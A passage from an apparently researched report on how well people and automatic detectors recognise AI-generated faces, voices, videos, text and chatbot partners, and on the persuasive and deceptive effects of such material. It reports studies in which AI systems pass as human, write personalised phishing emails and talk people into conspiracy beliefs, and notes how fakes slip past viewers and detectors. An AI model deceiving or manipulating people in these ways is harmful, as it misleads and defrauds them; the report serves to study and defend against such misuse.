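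Every interval includes 50%. The preprint, *As good as chance*, concluded that people consistently perform at chance level, but that is too strong, because the audio results are compatible with people being wrong most of the time or right five times out of six. The published version says more cautiously that detection was not significantly above chance.

Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 51 experiments on still pictures of faces, with 13,197 participants. Average accuracy was 56.1%, close to the 55.5% reported by Diel and colleagues, but this time significantly better than guessing. People also judged real faces more accurately than fake ones. That may explain a second figure from Diel and colleagues, who calculated from odds ratios that people detect only 39% of deepfakes. The two Diel figures are compatible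 if the 39% describes fakes alone and people tend to call things real.

### Faces and photographs

Scores vary far more between single experiments than these averages suggest. In Kim and Kim's *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), 1,664 people each judged ten real photographs and ten AI portraits, and scored 85% on average. In Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people took a similar online test and averaged 54%.

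The gap probably comes from the choice of pictures rather than the date or the participants, since both tests used generators available in 2025 and recruited mainly through social media and personal contacts. Pavão ran each prompt several times in Midjourney and kept the most realistic results, while Kim and Kim describe no such selection. A forger would also keep the best picture, so Pavão's lower figure is the better guide to deliberate deception. Even within Pavão's hand-picked set, accuracy on single images ranged from 26% to 87%.

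Kim and Kim also found large differences between people. On phones, accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age, or 24 points between the ages of 20 and 60. On computers, it fell by about nine points between the same ages. People chose their own device, so the screen may not be the reason for the larger drop on phones.

Portraits from newer generators can be easier to recognise than those from older ones. Guo and colleagues, whose catalogue of flaws in AI portraits appears above, tested 524 people on the same five generators. Each person saw portraits from only one of them, mixed with real photographs. Before any training, people answered correctly about 57% of the time with StyleGAN2, which dates from 2020, but 78% of the time with GPT-5 and 89% with Stable Diffusion 3.5. The researchers attribute the difference to an overly perfect look, which they found in more than half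 of the portraits from the two newest generators and in none from the older three.

The choice of real photographs may have contributed too. They came from the Flickr-Faces-HQ collection, which StyleGAN's developers had used to train it, so StyleGAN's fakes resemble them in framing and style. A GPT-5 portrait may stand out simply because it differs in these respects.

A prompt that asks for an ordinary, poor-quality photograph can remove the polished look that helps people recognise AI-made images. For *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) made fake evidence for consumer and insurance disputes, such as pictures of dented cars and spoiled food, using prompts that specified the poor lighting and cluttered backgrounds of real evidence photographs. The 136 participants were right 64.8% of the time overall, but only 48.5% of the time for Gemini-3-Pro-Image and 51.0% for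 Flux-2-Max, the two strongest of the six generators. The subjects of the pictures may also have made the fakes harder to spot, since a dented car door gives a viewer fewer clues than a face.

### Voices and videos

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2024) tested two separate abilities, recognising a speaker and recognising a fake. The study used voice clones of 220 Americans, made with the same commercial service as the fake Biden call.

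In the first test, 304 listeners heard pairs of short clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some of the voices were AI-generated. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners answered "same" about 80% of the time. When the clips came from two real people with similar voices, the typical listener answered "same" only 11% of the time, so listeners were not simply giving that answer for every pair.

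In the second test, another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones, clearly better than guessing. But these listeners had been asked to check for AI. The victim of a fraudulent call is more likely to wonder whether the caller is their boss, and the clones were much more convincing on that question. The listeners had never met the speakers, though, and the clips averaged only about five seconds. A colleague or relative would have more to compare the clone with.

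Listeners did worse with scripted scam calls. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, had human speakers and AI voices read the same four scripts, including a bank warning and news of a lottery prize. Twenty-two people heard 16 clips and answered correctly only 37.5% of the time. The researchers call this worse than chance, but participants could also answer "unsure", which counted as wrong. Someone who guessed on three clips out of four and was unsure about the fourth would average 37.5%. The sensitivity measure, $d'$, was close to zero, which fits guessing better than systematic error. With so few listeners and only two human speakers, the result is tentative.

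Experiments on video with sound have produced both high and low scores. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) showed 110 people videos from two older research collections. Their first judgements were right 63% of the time for one collection and 60% for the other. They correctly identified about three quarters of the real videos but only about half of the fakes.

In *What I See is What I Hear*, Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested people in person with 30 clips each. The 31 hearing participants were right 88% of the time, and the 49 deaf and hard-of-hearing participants 76%. Most of that gap came from authentic clips, which deaf and hard-of-hearing participants called fake 30% of the time and hearing participants 11%. When only the sound was fake, deaf participants without cochlear implants were right 41% of the time, so a forger who targets them can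 neglect the voice and concentrate on the lip movements.

In a study reported by the University of Florida (2026), participants did no better than chance at recognising fake pictures of faces but could spot many of the fake videos. Movement gives a generator more chances to make mistakes, which viewers can notice if the clip is long and clear enough.

### Conversations with a chatbot

In the DisElect experiments, most models' posts passed as human at least half the time, but readers could not question the writer. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) tested whether people could identify AI in conversation. Judges chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then decided which was the person. They chose GPT-4.5, which had been instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, 73% of the time. Guessing would have produced a rate of 50%, so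 the judges had noticed some difference between the two but misread it.

Llama 3.1 did less well with the same humanlike persona, winning 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance. GPT-4o, one of two baseline systems, won 21% of the time, about as often as ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

People may be better at telling an AI from a human if they have longer to talk. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, 2025) set no time limit, and only one participant mistook the language model for the human. Participants needed more than five minutes to decide. But the model, GPT-4, was already two years old, so the extra time may not have been the only reason they did well. Players of the online game *Human or Not?* (2023) had only two minutes and still identified their partner correctly in 68% of games.

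The most recent of these tests took place in Finnish, which its designers expected to make imitation harder. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that judges' final decisions were correct in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. With so few games, the true share of correct answers among definite decisions could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

### What training improves

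Diel and colleagues found an average accuracy of 65% when researchers tried to help participants, for example with feedback, AI assistance or fakes with exaggerated flaws. Stockner and colleagues found 62% for faces. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) reviewed 40 studies and found mixed results for training.

Guo and colleagues compared two kinds of training. One group watched a five-minute video about flaws in portraits from all five generators, while the other watched a shorter video about only the generator whose images they would judge. Both groups then answered practice questions with explanations and took a second test with new images. The table gives average accuracy on single images before and after training.

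| Generator | General training | Training on that generator |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 57% → 68% | 58% → 68% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65% → 72% | 65% → 79% |
| GRAM-HD | 73% → 77% | 70% → 83% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88% → 81% | 89% → 97% |
| GPT-5 | 75% → 76% | 82% → 94% |

General training made people worse at telling Stable Diffusion 3.5 images from real photographs. They already caught more than 90% of the fakes before training, and afterwards they mistook more real photographs for fakes. With StyleGAN3 and GPT-5, they also mistook more real photographs for fakes, but they caught enough additional fakes to make up for it.

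The study had no untrained group, so some of the improvement could come from practice or from an easier second set of pictures. That can't explain why specific training worked better with the newest generators, because both groups saw the same pictures. But outside an experiment, viewers don't know in advance which generator's pictures they will see.

Five months later, 342 of the participants returned, and their accuracy had not declined significantly. They judged the same images as in the second test, so memory may have helped. They scored about as well on 20 new images, but the researchers had not matched these for difficulty.

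Feedback alone seems to teach less. Hashmi and colleagues told participants the right answer after each video, then showed them the same videos again in a different order. Accuracy rose from 63% to 68% for one collection and from 60% to 68% for the other. People caught more fakes, while the false positive rate stayed at about a quarter. They still got nearly a third wrong after being told every answer. About a fifth of the judgements that had been right the first time were wrong the second time. Participants put their confidence at about 77%, some 12 points above their accuracy over both rounds.

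### Why advice about hands and teeth expires

Visible mistakes help people recognise fakes only while generators still make them. Guo and colleagues found mismatched earrings in more than half of the StyleGAN2 portraits with earrings, but in none of those from GPT-5. The GPT-5 portraits also had no malformed teeth. A viewer who has learned to check these details will find no such mistakes in a newer fake and may therefore trust it more.

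People who use generated images to deceive can also choose which ones to show. If one portrait in five has a badly drawn hand, the forger can discard that portrait, crop out the hand or generate another image. Victims will therefore see a given mistake at most as often as the generator makes it.

Old advice can also lead people to distrust genuine material, because some real people have crooked teeth and some real photographs are blurred or oddly lit. With voices, some clues have even begun to mislead listeners. Bhatti and colleagues' listeners took pauses and "um" as signs of a human speaker, but the researchers had written these into the scripts for both the AI and the human voices. Some listeners distrusted a voice because it was "too smooth" or too clear, though a person with a good microphone can sound the same. About 41% of the participants had taken part in security awareness programmes,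 and they got an average of 9.6 clips out of 16 wrong, hardly better than the group as a whole.

### Groups and experienced readers

On the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI, people work together to judge whether pictures and videos are AI-made. Some members post items whose origin they know, as a challenge, and software announces the group's verdict after 12 hours. Elmas (2026) checked 285 of these verdicts in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* and found that 72.3% were right. Calling every item real would have been right 58% of the time. Individual comments that gave a reason were right 66% of the time.

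The forum was more likely to mistake real items for AI-made ones than to miss fakes. It called 55 of the 166 real items AI-made and missed 24 of the 119 fakes. Over the year, it rejected real items more often but seems to have become better at identifying fakes. Elmas writes in the introduction that accuracy declined, but the overall trend was not statistically significant.

In principle, a majority vote can be much more accurate than the individual voters. If five people are each right 66% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right 78% of the time. On the forum, posts with at least four reasoned comments reached 85% accuracy, though there were only 27 of them, and posts with three comments reached only 45%. Mistakes are rarely independent, because a misleading picture misleads most people. Only 26% of Pavão's participants judged one picture correctly, so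 a vote among a large number of them would almost always get it wrong.

Groups also benefit because one member can find the source and tell the others. Only 4% of the reasoned comments mentioned a source check, such as a reverse image search, while 70% pointed to something visible or audible in the item. But source checks appeared in 21% of the software's summaries of whole discussions. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect, because most of the summaries concerned items whose origin the poster really wanted to know, and in the challenges the rules discouraged people from posting the answer.

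Experience with AI text can make people much better at recognising it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors…*, had people read 300 English articles. The majority vote of five frequent users was wrong about only one article, whereas people with little experience of the tools did about as well as guessing. The frequent users noticed words typical of the models, formulaic structure and a lack of originality. Five people are a very small sample, and later models may produce text with different patterns. For portraits, Kim and Kim found only a modest link between accuracy and how often people encountered AI content, and the link weakened when they adjusted for age and confidence.

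### Warned participants and ordinary viewers

Almost all these participants were looking for fakes, whereas people scrolling through a feed have no warning and little time to look. Pavão's participants took an average of seven seconds per picture, and their quickest answers were close to chance. He plausibly expects people to do worse at scrolling speed, but he did not test this. The identity test by Barrington and colleagues was closer to ordinary life because nobody had mentioned AI to the listeners. Most of them accepted the clones as the real person's voice.

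A warning may also just make people more suspicious. Pasternak and colleagues cite evidence that warned viewers reject more authentic clips but catch no more fakes. Suspicion does little harm in an experiment where half the items are fake, but in an ordinary feed, where real items greatly outnumber fakes, most of what a suspicious viewer rejects is likely to be real.

Outside experiments, viewers have context that participants lack, such as the source of a video. They can also phone the person it shows, as a Lead Stories reporter did with Zyon Lewis. But deceivers supply context too, such as the fake colleagues on the Arup call.

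## Experiments on belief and on trust in real recordings

People can believe a fake is real and still ignore its message, or recognise it as fake and still think less of the person it shows, so how well they detect fakes is a poor guide to harm. Researchers also measure whether people believe the false claim, whether they act on it, and whether they start to doubt real material. A fake video of a mayor taking a bribe might convince a voter that she is corrupt, lead him to vote against her, or make him dismiss a genuine video of another mayor a month later. Most of the evidence concerns belief, because a survey can measure it in minutes.

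### Propaganda by GPT-3 and by newer models

For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues took six articles from covert campaigns that probably originated in Iran or Russia and had GPT-3 write three new articles on each topic. In December 2021, they surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each person read articles on two of the topics and said whether they agreed with the main claim of each, for example that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the border wall with Mexico. They also answered for the other four topics without having read anything about them, and those answers served as the comparison.

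| What respondents had read | Agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, without two articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, after a person improved the prompt | 46.4% |
| GPT-3, improved prompt and best article on each topic | 52.7% |

With very little human help, GPT-3 did nearly as well as the original writers. The gap was no longer statistically significant once a person improved the prompt or discarded the two articles that missed the point.

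The last row is less impressive than it looks. Goldstein and colleagues picked the best of three articles on each topic by looking at the respondents' answers, which a propagandist wouldn't have, and the article that scores best does so partly by chance. The original writers had only one attempt per topic. Their articles were also a low standard to beat, since only 38.7% of readers found them trustworthy.

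Tests of models newer than GPT-3 have produced similar results. Bengio and colleagues list an experiment with 25,982 people in which a single AI-written message on a policy issue shifted agreement by about 9 percentage points, compared with 8 for a human-written message. As with the DCWeekly articles, the AI text was about as persuasive as the human text.

Both effects are less than half the size of those in the GPT-3 experiment. The two studies may have measured agreement differently, but the choice of topics probably explains more of the difference. Few Americans had an opinion on Saudi funding for the border wall, so one article could supply most of what they knew about it. But people have usually already heard arguments about a familiar policy.

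Better models seem to persuade more, but the gain is gradual. In an experiment with 76,977 people and 17 models, persuasiveness rose by about 1.8 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used for training, so a thousandfold increase would add about 5.4 points. These experiments predate the models of late 2026. Developers can also increase the effect by training a model specifically to persuade.

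### One message in many wordings

A single article may matter less than the impression that many people are repeating the same claim. Campaigns have long created this impression by having many accounts post identical text. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether varied wording works better. They took posts from two real American campaigns, one claiming that the 2020 election was stolen and the other that an elite was exploiting the Covid pandemic, and had GPT-3.5 paraphrase them. The paraphrasing made the vocabulary 44% more varied but largely preserved the meaning. The 1,200 participants saw the identical posts, the paraphrases or unrelated posts.

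Neither version significantly increased belief in the false claims. The largest estimated increases were about 0.13 points on a six-point scale, for belief in the exact claim among people who had just read the paraphrases and for belief in a related claim among those who had read the identical posts. Repetition increases belief most when people are unsure about a claim, and most participants already rejected these claims. In an exploratory analysis, belief in the exact claim rose more among Republicans, who found the claims more plausible to begin with.

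The paraphrases made people think that slightly more of the public agreed with the campaign's message. The identical posts had an estimated effect about 70% as large, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two versions could easily be chance, so these results don't show that paraphrasing works better than copying.

People who saw identical posts were also less willing to share them than the comparison group was to share unrelated posts. Paraphrased posts caused no significant drop. Avoiding that drop may be the main advantage of paraphrasing with readers.

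### Does video add anything?

In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) invented a scandal about Elizabeth Warren, who had run for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination. They made the deepfake with a professional actor and industry partners. In autumn 2020, a representative sample of 5,724 Americans scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed that might include the scandal as a video, an audio recording or text.

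The deepfake video deceived 42% of viewers, the audio 44% and the text 42%, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The video slightly worsened opinions of Warren, but not significantly more than the other versions or an ordinary attack advert. Many people evidently cared more about whether the event was plausible than about the medium. In a second task, 89% recognised a deepfake of Donald Trump announcing his resignation, but only 21% recognised one of Hillary Clinton criticising her opponent's tax plan.

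Other comparisons have produced different results. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies and found only six that compared deepfakes with another form of misinformation. In two, deepfakes were no better than text at creating false memories. Two others found them no more credible than text, while the last two found them more credible and more vivid. Few of the studies checked the quality of their deepfakes, so a null result may only mean that the video was poor.

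Two experiments published in 2026 support the sceptics. In *Beyond textual disinformation*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) tested 982 Americans on two topics, comparing false text with AI-made pictures and with real videos taken out of context. Visual material did not consistently outperform text. Video was more credible and engaging than text only on the Russian invasion of Ukraine, and that video was real footage presented in a false context.

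*The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* (2026) compared an AI-generated video with three written versions of the same foreign policy scenario. The video changed policy preferences about as much as a long text and more than a short one. An experimenter who compared the video with only the short text might have mistaken the effect of extra detail for an effect of video.

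On this evidence, video adds little to a false story once somebody is paying attention to it, but that finding doesn't apply to impersonation fraud. A written news report could convey Warren's supposed words, but the Arup employee needed to believe that his boss was giving him instructions, and a face and voice help to establish that in a way that text can't.

Asking people whether a video seems credible can also miss part of its effect. In *Beyond Credibility* (2025), 802 people saw a deepfake, a crudely edited video or a real video in a false context, all with the same politician and false message. Viewers found the deepfake and the crude edit unconvincing, yet both left them with a false belief. The deepfake also worsened their opinion of the politician.

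### From a survey to a feed

Participants in most of these experiments had to read or watch the material, but outside a survey, most people never encounter a given piece of propaganda. If one American in a thousand read a GPT-3 article and reacted as Goldstein's respondents did, national agreement with its claim would rise by about 0.02 percentage points.

Forced exposure could also hide an advantage of video. Tech Policy Press's *Video may be more believable than text but not necessarily more persuasive* notes that video may be better at stopping people as they scroll. If so, a video could persuade more people than text does, even if it is no more persuasive to each viewer.

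Every study in the review by Ching and colleagues also measured the outcome immediately after people had seen the deepfake. The effects may fade within days, or they may grow, because people sometimes remember a message after forgetting why they distrusted it (the sleeper effect). Nobody can tell from these studies which is more common with deepfakes.

People also risk little by stating a belief. Someone who has just read that sanctions caused a shortage of medicine in Syria may tick "agree" because the article said so, without thinking much about it. A better test is whether people act on the belief when they could lose something by doing so.

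### Clicks on phishing emails

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) measured behaviour directly by recording who clicked the link in emails that imitated phishing. The researchers recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, and randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25. They told participants to expect targeted marketing emails. Participants did not know that the emails would imitate phishing or that their clicks would be recorded.

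| Email | Clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, edited to pass filters | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

The AI emails clearly did better than the spam. Whether they matched the human experts' emails is much less certain, because with so few people the true rate behind the 54% result could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters.

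To write its emails, an AI system researched each recipient online, found accurate and useful information in 88% of cases, and tailored the message to that person's work. The human experts wrote a single invitation to a research project and sent it to their whole group. The experiment therefore compared personalized AI emails with a good general email written by people, and the experts might have done better if they had researched each recipient too.

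Few criminals could afford that. An expert's general email suits 25 people at similar universities but not thousands of strangers, whereas software can repeat its research for each new target. Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when it targets large audiences. They calculated this figure rather than measuring it, since the experiment ended when people clicked the link. Nobody entered a password or lost money, and many people who click on a link would stop at the next step.

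*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) supports the idea that personal detail is a large part of what makes phishing emails convincing. Participants rated AI-written emails that drew on public social media data as less suspicious than real phishing samples. Personalisation was weak in seven of the ten AI emails they found most suspicious, but in only two of the ten they found least suspicious. However, these are ratings, and people who rate emails in a study know that some may be fraudulent.

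There is little evidence on other kinds of action. Deepfake researchers have mostly asked whether people would share a video, and Ching and colleagues found no study that measured votes or any other real-life behaviour. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate from outside the laboratory that consumer complaints written with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation. Those payments were real-life behaviour, though the complaints were not necessarily deceptive.

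### Persuasion in conversation

Unlike a finished article or video, a chatbot can answer a person's objections one by one. In an experiment with 2,190 people, three exchanges with a chatbot reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by 16.5 points, and the effect lasted at least two months. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that conversations can also raise such beliefs. In a quiz with money at stake, AI changed people's answers by 17 points and human persuaders by 9. These effects are large, but a deceiver must first get the target to talk to a chatbot, which romance scammers routinely manage and people who post propaganda on websites usually don't.

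### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. The more people know about deepfakes, the more plausible such a denial becomes, even if nobody has made a fake of that person.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested this in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read or watched a real, arguably offensive statement by one of four politicians, two from each party. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw one of two false denials written by the researchers. One denial stressed that people can no longer know what is true, and the other blamed the politician's opponents. The table shows how much each denial raised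 support for the politician compared with silence, in standard deviations (in this field, 0.2 is a medium-sized effect).

| How people learned of the scandal | "Nobody can know what is true" | "My opponents are behind this" |
|---|---|---|
| Text, four experiments combined | +0.17 | +0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Video, November 2022 | No significant effect | +0.14 |

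Denials of written reports worked on supporters, independents and even opponents. In the first experiment, they reduced the share of people unwilling to support the politician from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Denials mostly failed against video. The strongest evidence for a liar's dividend therefore concerns written reports, although most discussion of the term is about recordings.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit depends on people's awareness of fakes, since politicians were denying true stories long before deepfakes. Schiff and colleagues compared the first kind of denial, alleging misinformation, with an apology and with a plain "I never said that". Alleging misinformation worked better than apologising, but its advantage over the plain denial was small enough to be due to chance.

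The effect on belief was also inconsistent. In the last experiment, which asked most clearly whether the politician had made the statement, the denials lowered the share of people who believed it from 44% to about 36%. Earlier experiments found no significant change. Some people may have supported the politician for fighting back while still believing the story.

The video results may not hold today. In 2022 a viewer could reasonably think that a clear video of a politician was too difficult to fake, but that is no longer a good reason to believe one. The only successful denial of a video came in the later of the two experiments, when 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in the earlier one. But the later experiment took place just after an election, when party loyalties were probably stronger, so the change can't be attributed to awareness of deepfakes alone.

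Real-world denials don't always succeed either. In September 2025, when asked about a video of someone throwing a bag out of an upper White House window, President Trump said it was probably AI. His staff had already told reporters that it showed a contractor doing maintenance. Trump added that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI.

People other than the person in a recording can also claim that it is fake. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, AI-made videos were so common that social media users dismissed a genuine video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as fake. The doubt harmed Netanyahu instead of protecting him, and he posted another video to prove that he was alive.

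In an earlier case from Sudan, the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed in July 2023 that AI had produced a leaked recording of him, but the recording was authentic. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, analysed 105 of the most-liked comments under his statement. About 91% expressed distrust of him and 2% believed him. Popular comments are a poor sample of public opinion, and many of the commenters already disliked Ardol. The most common argument against him was that AI could not have produced such a complicated recording, with inside jokes and voices talking over each other. That argument was sensible in 2023 but is weak now.

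### Doubt after deepfakes and warnings

People also reject genuine recordings when no one has falsely called them fake. In the study by Barari and colleagues, half of the Republicans but only 20% of the Democrats believed that a real leaked clip of Barack Obama was authentic. For a real clip of Trump urging caution about Covid, 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats believed it was authentic. Party loyalty affected how people judged the real clips more than how they judged the deepfakes.

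Seeing a deepfake may add to this doubt. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed a deepfake of Obama to a representative sample of 2,005 people, some of whom saw a version without the ending that reveals the trick. The shortened version did not clearly mislead viewers, but it left many unsure whether the video was real, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less. The link between uncertainty and lower trust is the weakest finding, because the researchers assigned the videos at random but could not assign uncertainty. People who already distrust the news may be quicker to say they are unsure. Schiff and colleagues found that a single false claim of misinformation did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence, though that trust was already low.

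Warnings can cause doubt too. In Clark and Lewandowsky's *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), actors played a fictional official who confesses to taking a bribe. Some participants saw the real performance and others saw a deepfake of it. Before watching, they received no warning, a general warning that deepfakes exist, or a specific warning that this video was a deepfake. The table shows how guilty participants in the second of three experiments thought the official was, on a scale from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely).

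| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Real | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

People who saw a version with the confession drowned out by noise averaged −0.29. A specific warning therefore removed much of the deepfake's influence, but not all. In each experiment, a large minority or a small majority of those who accepted that the video was fake still cited it as a reason for thinking the person guilty. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports that discrediting the supposed witness in a deepfake did not make a warning more effective.

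The remaining influence is hard to interpret because the official was fictional and participants knew almost nothing about him beyond the video. Some may have treated the confession as part of the story they were supposed to judge. With a real official, people would have other information and might find it easier to disregard a fake.

The general warning also reduced the influence of a true confession, from 2.18 to 1.49, without making people significantly more likely to call the video fake. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against general warnings. This advice is open to some doubt, because the same warning reduced the influence of the deepfake by twice as much. But with about 40 people in each group, the experiment was too small to establish that the warning affected fakes more than genuine videos.

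A false warning about a specific video is closer to what a liar would use. In the second experiment, people told that the real video was a deepfake tended to believe the warning. In the third, which used a video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat, the same false warning had no significant effect on whether viewers thought the real video was fake.

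## Tests of automatic detectors for images, video and audio

People cannot inspect every upload to a large platform, so companies use detectors to flag items that may be synthetic. Some detectors score above 90% AUROC on datasets that researchers have used for years, but in tests published in 2026, several of these detectors did little better than guessing on recent fakes.

### How a detector works

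To build a detector, developers label many items as real or synthetic and train a neural network to separate the two groups. They don't specify which traces the network should use, but researchers have identified some that it can use.

A face swap leaves a seam where the software merged the new face into the frame. The skin on one side may be slightly sharper or less grainy than on the other. Miyachi and Uys (2026) mention in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* that developers can train a detector to find these seams by simulating them in ordinary pictures, without using any deepfakes.

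Many generators enlarge a small picture as one of their steps, which leaves faint, regular patterns among neighbouring pixels. People rarely see these patterns, but software can find them by separating the finest detail from the broad areas of light and shade. In a video with sound, a detector can also check whether the mouth movements match the soundtrack. Lips close for the sounds p, b and m, so an open mouth during one of these sounds is suspicious.

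The last step of many detectors is a weighted sum, which a standard formula turns into a probability:

$$P(\text{fake})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w_1z_1+w_2z_2)}}$$

In an invented detector, $z_1$ measures the seam around the face, $z_2$ measures the pixel pattern, and training has set $b$ to −3, $w_1$ to 1.5 and $w_2$ to 0.5. A face swap with a seam of 2 and a pattern of 1 gives a sum of 0.5, which converts to a 62% probability that the video is fake. If a website shrinks the video and the pattern disappears, the probability drops to 50%. A video generated from scratch has no pasted face and therefore no seam, so with a pattern of 1 its probability is only 8%. Real detectors use far more measurements, most of which have no name, but they can fail for the same reasons.

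### Generators that the detector never saw

Deepfake-Eval-2024 is a collection of deepfakes that circulated on social media in 2024. Miyachi and Uys report that the AUROC of open-source detectors was 45–50% lower on it than on academic test sets. A detector that loses half of a near-perfect score does about as well as guessing, which scores 50%. No commercial detector reached 90% accuracy on the collection. Researchers often don't know which generator made a fake they found online or how many times platforms have compressed it, so such collections give little evidence about why detectors do worse on them.

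Shykula and colleagues controlled these conditions in DF26, published in September 2026. They took 271 real clips of one person speaking and had seven recent models generate 2,420 counterparts, either from a description of the real clip or from its first frame. All clips are silent, five seconds long and the same size. Nine detectors that had scored between 76% and 94% AUROC on an older collection, Celeb-DF++, scored between 44% and 70% on DF26. The detector that scored highest on Celeb-DF++ fell from 94% to 50%.

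All nine detectors were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. Celeb-DF++ also consists of manipulated faces, but DF26 has wholly generated scenes. The drop therefore reflects both newer generators and a different kind of fake, and a developer could fairly object that these detectors were not trained to detect wholly generated scenes.

To test how much the training data mattered, Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD-PE, the best of the nine detectors, on DF26. Each training run used only official statements, a category with just 71 real clips, and fakes from a single generator. They then tested each retrained detector on casual videos and studio interviews. The table gives the AUROC on the four commercial generators and the average over all ten sets of fakes.

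| Training fakes | Grok Imagine 1.0 | Kling 3.0 | Veo 3.1 | Wan 2.6 | All ten sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 67% | 71% | 77% | 88% | 76% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 97% | 70% | 96% | 93% | 82% |
| Wan 2.2 | 89% | 51% | 81% | 88% | 77% |
| LTX 2.3 | 75% | 66% | 73% | 74% | 72% |

Training the detector on a few dozen clips from HunyuanVideo nearly fixed its failure on videos from Grok and Veo, although it had seen no clips from either. Old training data therefore explains much of the original failure. But training on recent fakes doesn't always help. The HunyuanVideo clips didn't improve detection of videos from Kling, and training on fakes from LTX made the detector worse on average than training on the 2019 collection had.

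People did about as well on DF26 as the best detector, GenD-PE. In 232 sessions, mostly with students at technical universities, participants recognised 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real clips, an average of 64%. GenD-PE also gets about 64% right if its threshold is set to give equal error rates on real and fake clips.

Participants and detectors failed on different clips, evidently because detectors use different traces from the ones people notice. When LTX worked from a real first frame, participants called only 25% of its clips fake, about the same as the 24% of real clips they called fake. All nine detectors scored above 60% AUROC on those LTX clips. Participants caught 77% of Grok's fakes, while eight of the nine detectors scored below 50% AUROC on them.

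In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found similar failures with footage of wars, disasters and other emergencies. Their collection, RA-Bench, has 1,830 real clips and 16,056 fakes. Nine generators made the fakes from the first frame of a real clip and a description, much as a propagandist might animate a genuine photograph.

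Seven conventional detectors had scored between 68% and 99% AUROC on older material. On RA-Bench, their average score was between 44% and 57%, depending on the generator. In 26 of the 63 detector-generator pairs, the score was below 50%, meaning the detector more often rated the real clip as more likely to be fake than the fake one. Reversing the detector's verdicts would not fix this, because scores vary by generator and a user rarely knows which generator made a video. One detector, D3, scored 24% on clips from Runway but 58% on clips from LTX.

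Detectors can also become outdated quickly. BitMind, the company where Miyachi and Uys work, keeps retraining its detector on new fakes. On images from generators absent from the November version's training data, that version scored 84% AUROC and the April 2026 version scored 90%. On video, the score rose from 86% to 94%. These are a company's results for its own product, but they fit the DF26 retraining results. They also suggest that a broadly trained detector loses accuracy gradually, rather than suddenly when a new generator appears.

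### Shortcuts in the training data

A detector may learn a difference between real and fake items that is unrelated to how a generator works. Liang and colleagues found an example in Skyra, a detector built on a model that handles both pictures and text. Skyra receives 16 frames from a clip, each labelled with its time. One version of Skyra caught 34% of the clips when the generator Wan 2.2 made them in varying lengths, but 96% when Wan 2.2 used the same pictures and descriptions to make clips all lasting about five seconds.

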